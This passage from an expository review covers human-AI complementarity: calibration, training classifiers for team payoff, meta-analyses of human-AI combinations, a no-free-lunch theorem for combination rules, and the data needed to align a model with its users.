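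When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. One of these groups saw an unbiased sample of cards, which could mislead people in fewer games, so alignment may not explain that group's whole advantage. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated its AI within levels of human confidence. The recalibration, which used data from 302 of the participants, reduced the average alignment error by about two-thirds and improved final guesses by about 2 points.

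### The most accurate model and the best teammate

Complementarity means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. A developer might try to achieve it by building the most accurate model possible, but Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, explain why this can fail. They consider a user who either accepts the model's answer or solves the problem personally. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β, and solving the problem costs λ in effort. If the user is right with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is at least

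a − λ / (1 + β).

For a user who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold for accepting an answer is 75%. Two invented models, both perfectly calibrated, answer 100 problems. The first gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70 right, so the user solves all 100 problems and earns 50 points. The second gives 40 answers 95% confidence, of which 38 are right, and 60 answers 50% confidence, of which 30 are right. The user accepts the 40 high-confidence answers for 36 points and solves the other 60 problems for 30, for a total of 66. The second model leads to a higher score with only 68 correct answers because a model's accuracy doesn't affect the score on problems the user solves.

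Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximize the team's expected points instead of their own accuracy. They used two kinds of classifier on four real datasets, covering loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's expected points rose in six of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset, but the points a simulated user would actually earn fell in all eight.

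They attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective and the actual payoff. The formula suggests a more specific cause. When the user accepts an answer, the objective doesn't count the actual result. With β = 1, it awards twice the probability that the model gave to the correct label, minus 1. An answer with a true 80% chance of being right gains the user 0.6 points on average, which is better than the 0.5 from solving the problem. But if the model honestly states 80%, the objective credits it with only

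0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The model can raise this to 0.6 by reporting 100% confidence, or to 0.5 by reporting confidence so low that the user takes over. The objective is therefore not a proper scoring rule, although Bansal and colleagues say it encourages calibrated confidence. On the credit-risk data, the trained classifiers gave low confidence for every case. As a result, the user of a simple linear classifier scored 0.50 points per case, compared with 0.575 after ordinary training.

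Training the model to improve the team's performance need not have this effect. A proper scoring rule that puts most of its weight on thresholds near 75% would also focus on the cases where the model's confidence affects the user's choice, and the model would still score best on average by reporting the true probability.

### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either result.

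Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people recognized 81% of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

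The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier ones, but the results are similar. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways too.

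The optimizer's curse probably makes the shortfall look slightly too large, because the comparison is with the higher of two measured averages. If people and AI were equally good, and each average were as noisy as one from 50 participants, the higher average would be about 0.08 standard deviations too high, which is too small to explain the overall result.

But a shortfall does not show that people reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show this only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how the experimenter will score them and how the information they see relates to the outcome. The best decision can also turn out badly, as when someone takes an umbrella because a reliable forecast predicted rain, but the day stays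 dry.

Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Thirty-nine concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the task, to support that conclusion. In the diagnosis example, an experimenter who showed doctors only the calibrated scores could not fault them for trusting a 70% score more than a 60% one.

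### No free lunch

Using a fixed rule to combine the person's and the model's opinions could avoid some human error, but calibration alone does not prevent the rule from being less accurate than both. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more agents into an answer to a yes-or-no question. If such a rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every situation, it must essentially always follow the same agent.

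A natural rule is to follow whoever is more confident. Here is an invented set of 15 cases where it fails:

| Model's probability of "yes" | Doctor's probability of "yes" | Cases | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 3 | No |
| 40% | 70% | 3 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 7 | Yes |
| 40% | 40% | 2 | Yes |

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 15 yes-or-no questions, and a rule picks whichever answer has the higher confidence. Each says "yes" with 70% confidence on ten questions and "no" with 60% confidence on the other five. Both are calibrated, since their "yes" answers are right seven times out of ten and their "no" answers three times out of five. Each therefore gets 10 of the 15 right alone. They disagree on six questions, and the rule answers "yes" to all six because 70% is higher than 60%. The correct answer to all six is "no", and the rule gets only 7 of the 15 right. Someone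 who knew that the correct answer is "yes" when the two agree and "no" when they disagree could get all 15 right.

The one exception to the theorem is an agent who is completely certain and calibrated. Nothing the others say can change the answer in that case, so a designer can safely let that agent overrule the rest. Otherwise, the designer needs either independent opinions or data on how the opinions and the outcome occur together.

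Another approach requires more than ordinary calibration. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes cross-calibration, which requires a forecast to remain correct given the other party's forecast. In the table, the model would have to change its 70% to zero after receiving the doctor's 40%. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies exchanges in which two parties take turns making forecasts that meet a similar requirement in every round. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that such protocols can guarantee agreement without assuming either party is a perfect Bayesian. But a developer can recalibrate only the model, and the doctor would still have to learn how to respond.

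### When both have seen the same evidence

How much a person's judgment should change a model's estimate depends on how much their information overlaps with the model's. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis an 80% chance, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time agrees. If their errors are independent, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the doctor has only looked at the same image and noticed nothing new, the chance is still 80%.

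In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a method that multiplies the odds in this way. They combined an image classifier for skin lesions with simulated experts and varied the classifier's calibration. When the expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best calibrated classifier gave the best combined predictions. When the expert saw only the image, the worst calibrated classifier gave the highest combined accuracy. Better calibration of the model therefore does not always improve the combined predictions. A system that assigns each case to either the model or the doctor avoids double counting, but it cannot detect when the doctor is the better choice because of information the model lacks.

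People can make the same mistake without using a formula. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the decision should always go to the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

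A person may also not know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a forecaster can use an AI's forecasts with a guarantee of doing better than without them. In their basic model, the condition is

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise).

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. If δ is 0.2 and 30% of the variation is noise, γ must be below 0.06. A more skilled forecaster has less noise, so the limit on γ is lower. If the errors are negatively correlated, the condition holds whenever δ is positive.

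On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, people's errors and those of GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every good forecaster is wrong in the same direction. For the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Prompting the model to reason against the obvious answer lowered it to −0.34, but combining the model's forecasts with people's gave a squared error only about 6% lower than people's forecasts alone.

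Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much routing some questions from a model to people could improve accuracy on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78%. Routing by recalibrated confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones.

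### What a designer would have to collect

To align a model with its users, a designer needs records of the model's score, the person's judgement and confidence before they saw the advice, and the correct answer. Ordinary calibration data don't include the person's judgement, and asking for it takes time in every case.

The records must also cover each combination of score and human confidence. Estimating a frequency to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 384 cases. Eight ranges of scores and three levels of human confidence make 24 combinations, which need about 9,200 cases if they are equally common. If one level of human confidence occurs in only 5% of cases, the total rises to about 61,000. Halving the margin of error quadruples these numbers.

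Pooling many users makes this feasible, but it assumes that they all mean the same thing by "sure". One doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need about 460 working days to supply 9,200 cases. By then the hospital may have replaced the model, and the doctor's judgement may have changed. In many of those cases, nobody would ever learn the correct diagnosis.

In the exception to the no-free-lunch theorem, one party makes the decisions and the other overrules it only when certain. This arrangement needs less data because the designer has to check only the claims of certainty. A designer who checks about 300 of them and finds no errors can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such claims are wrong.
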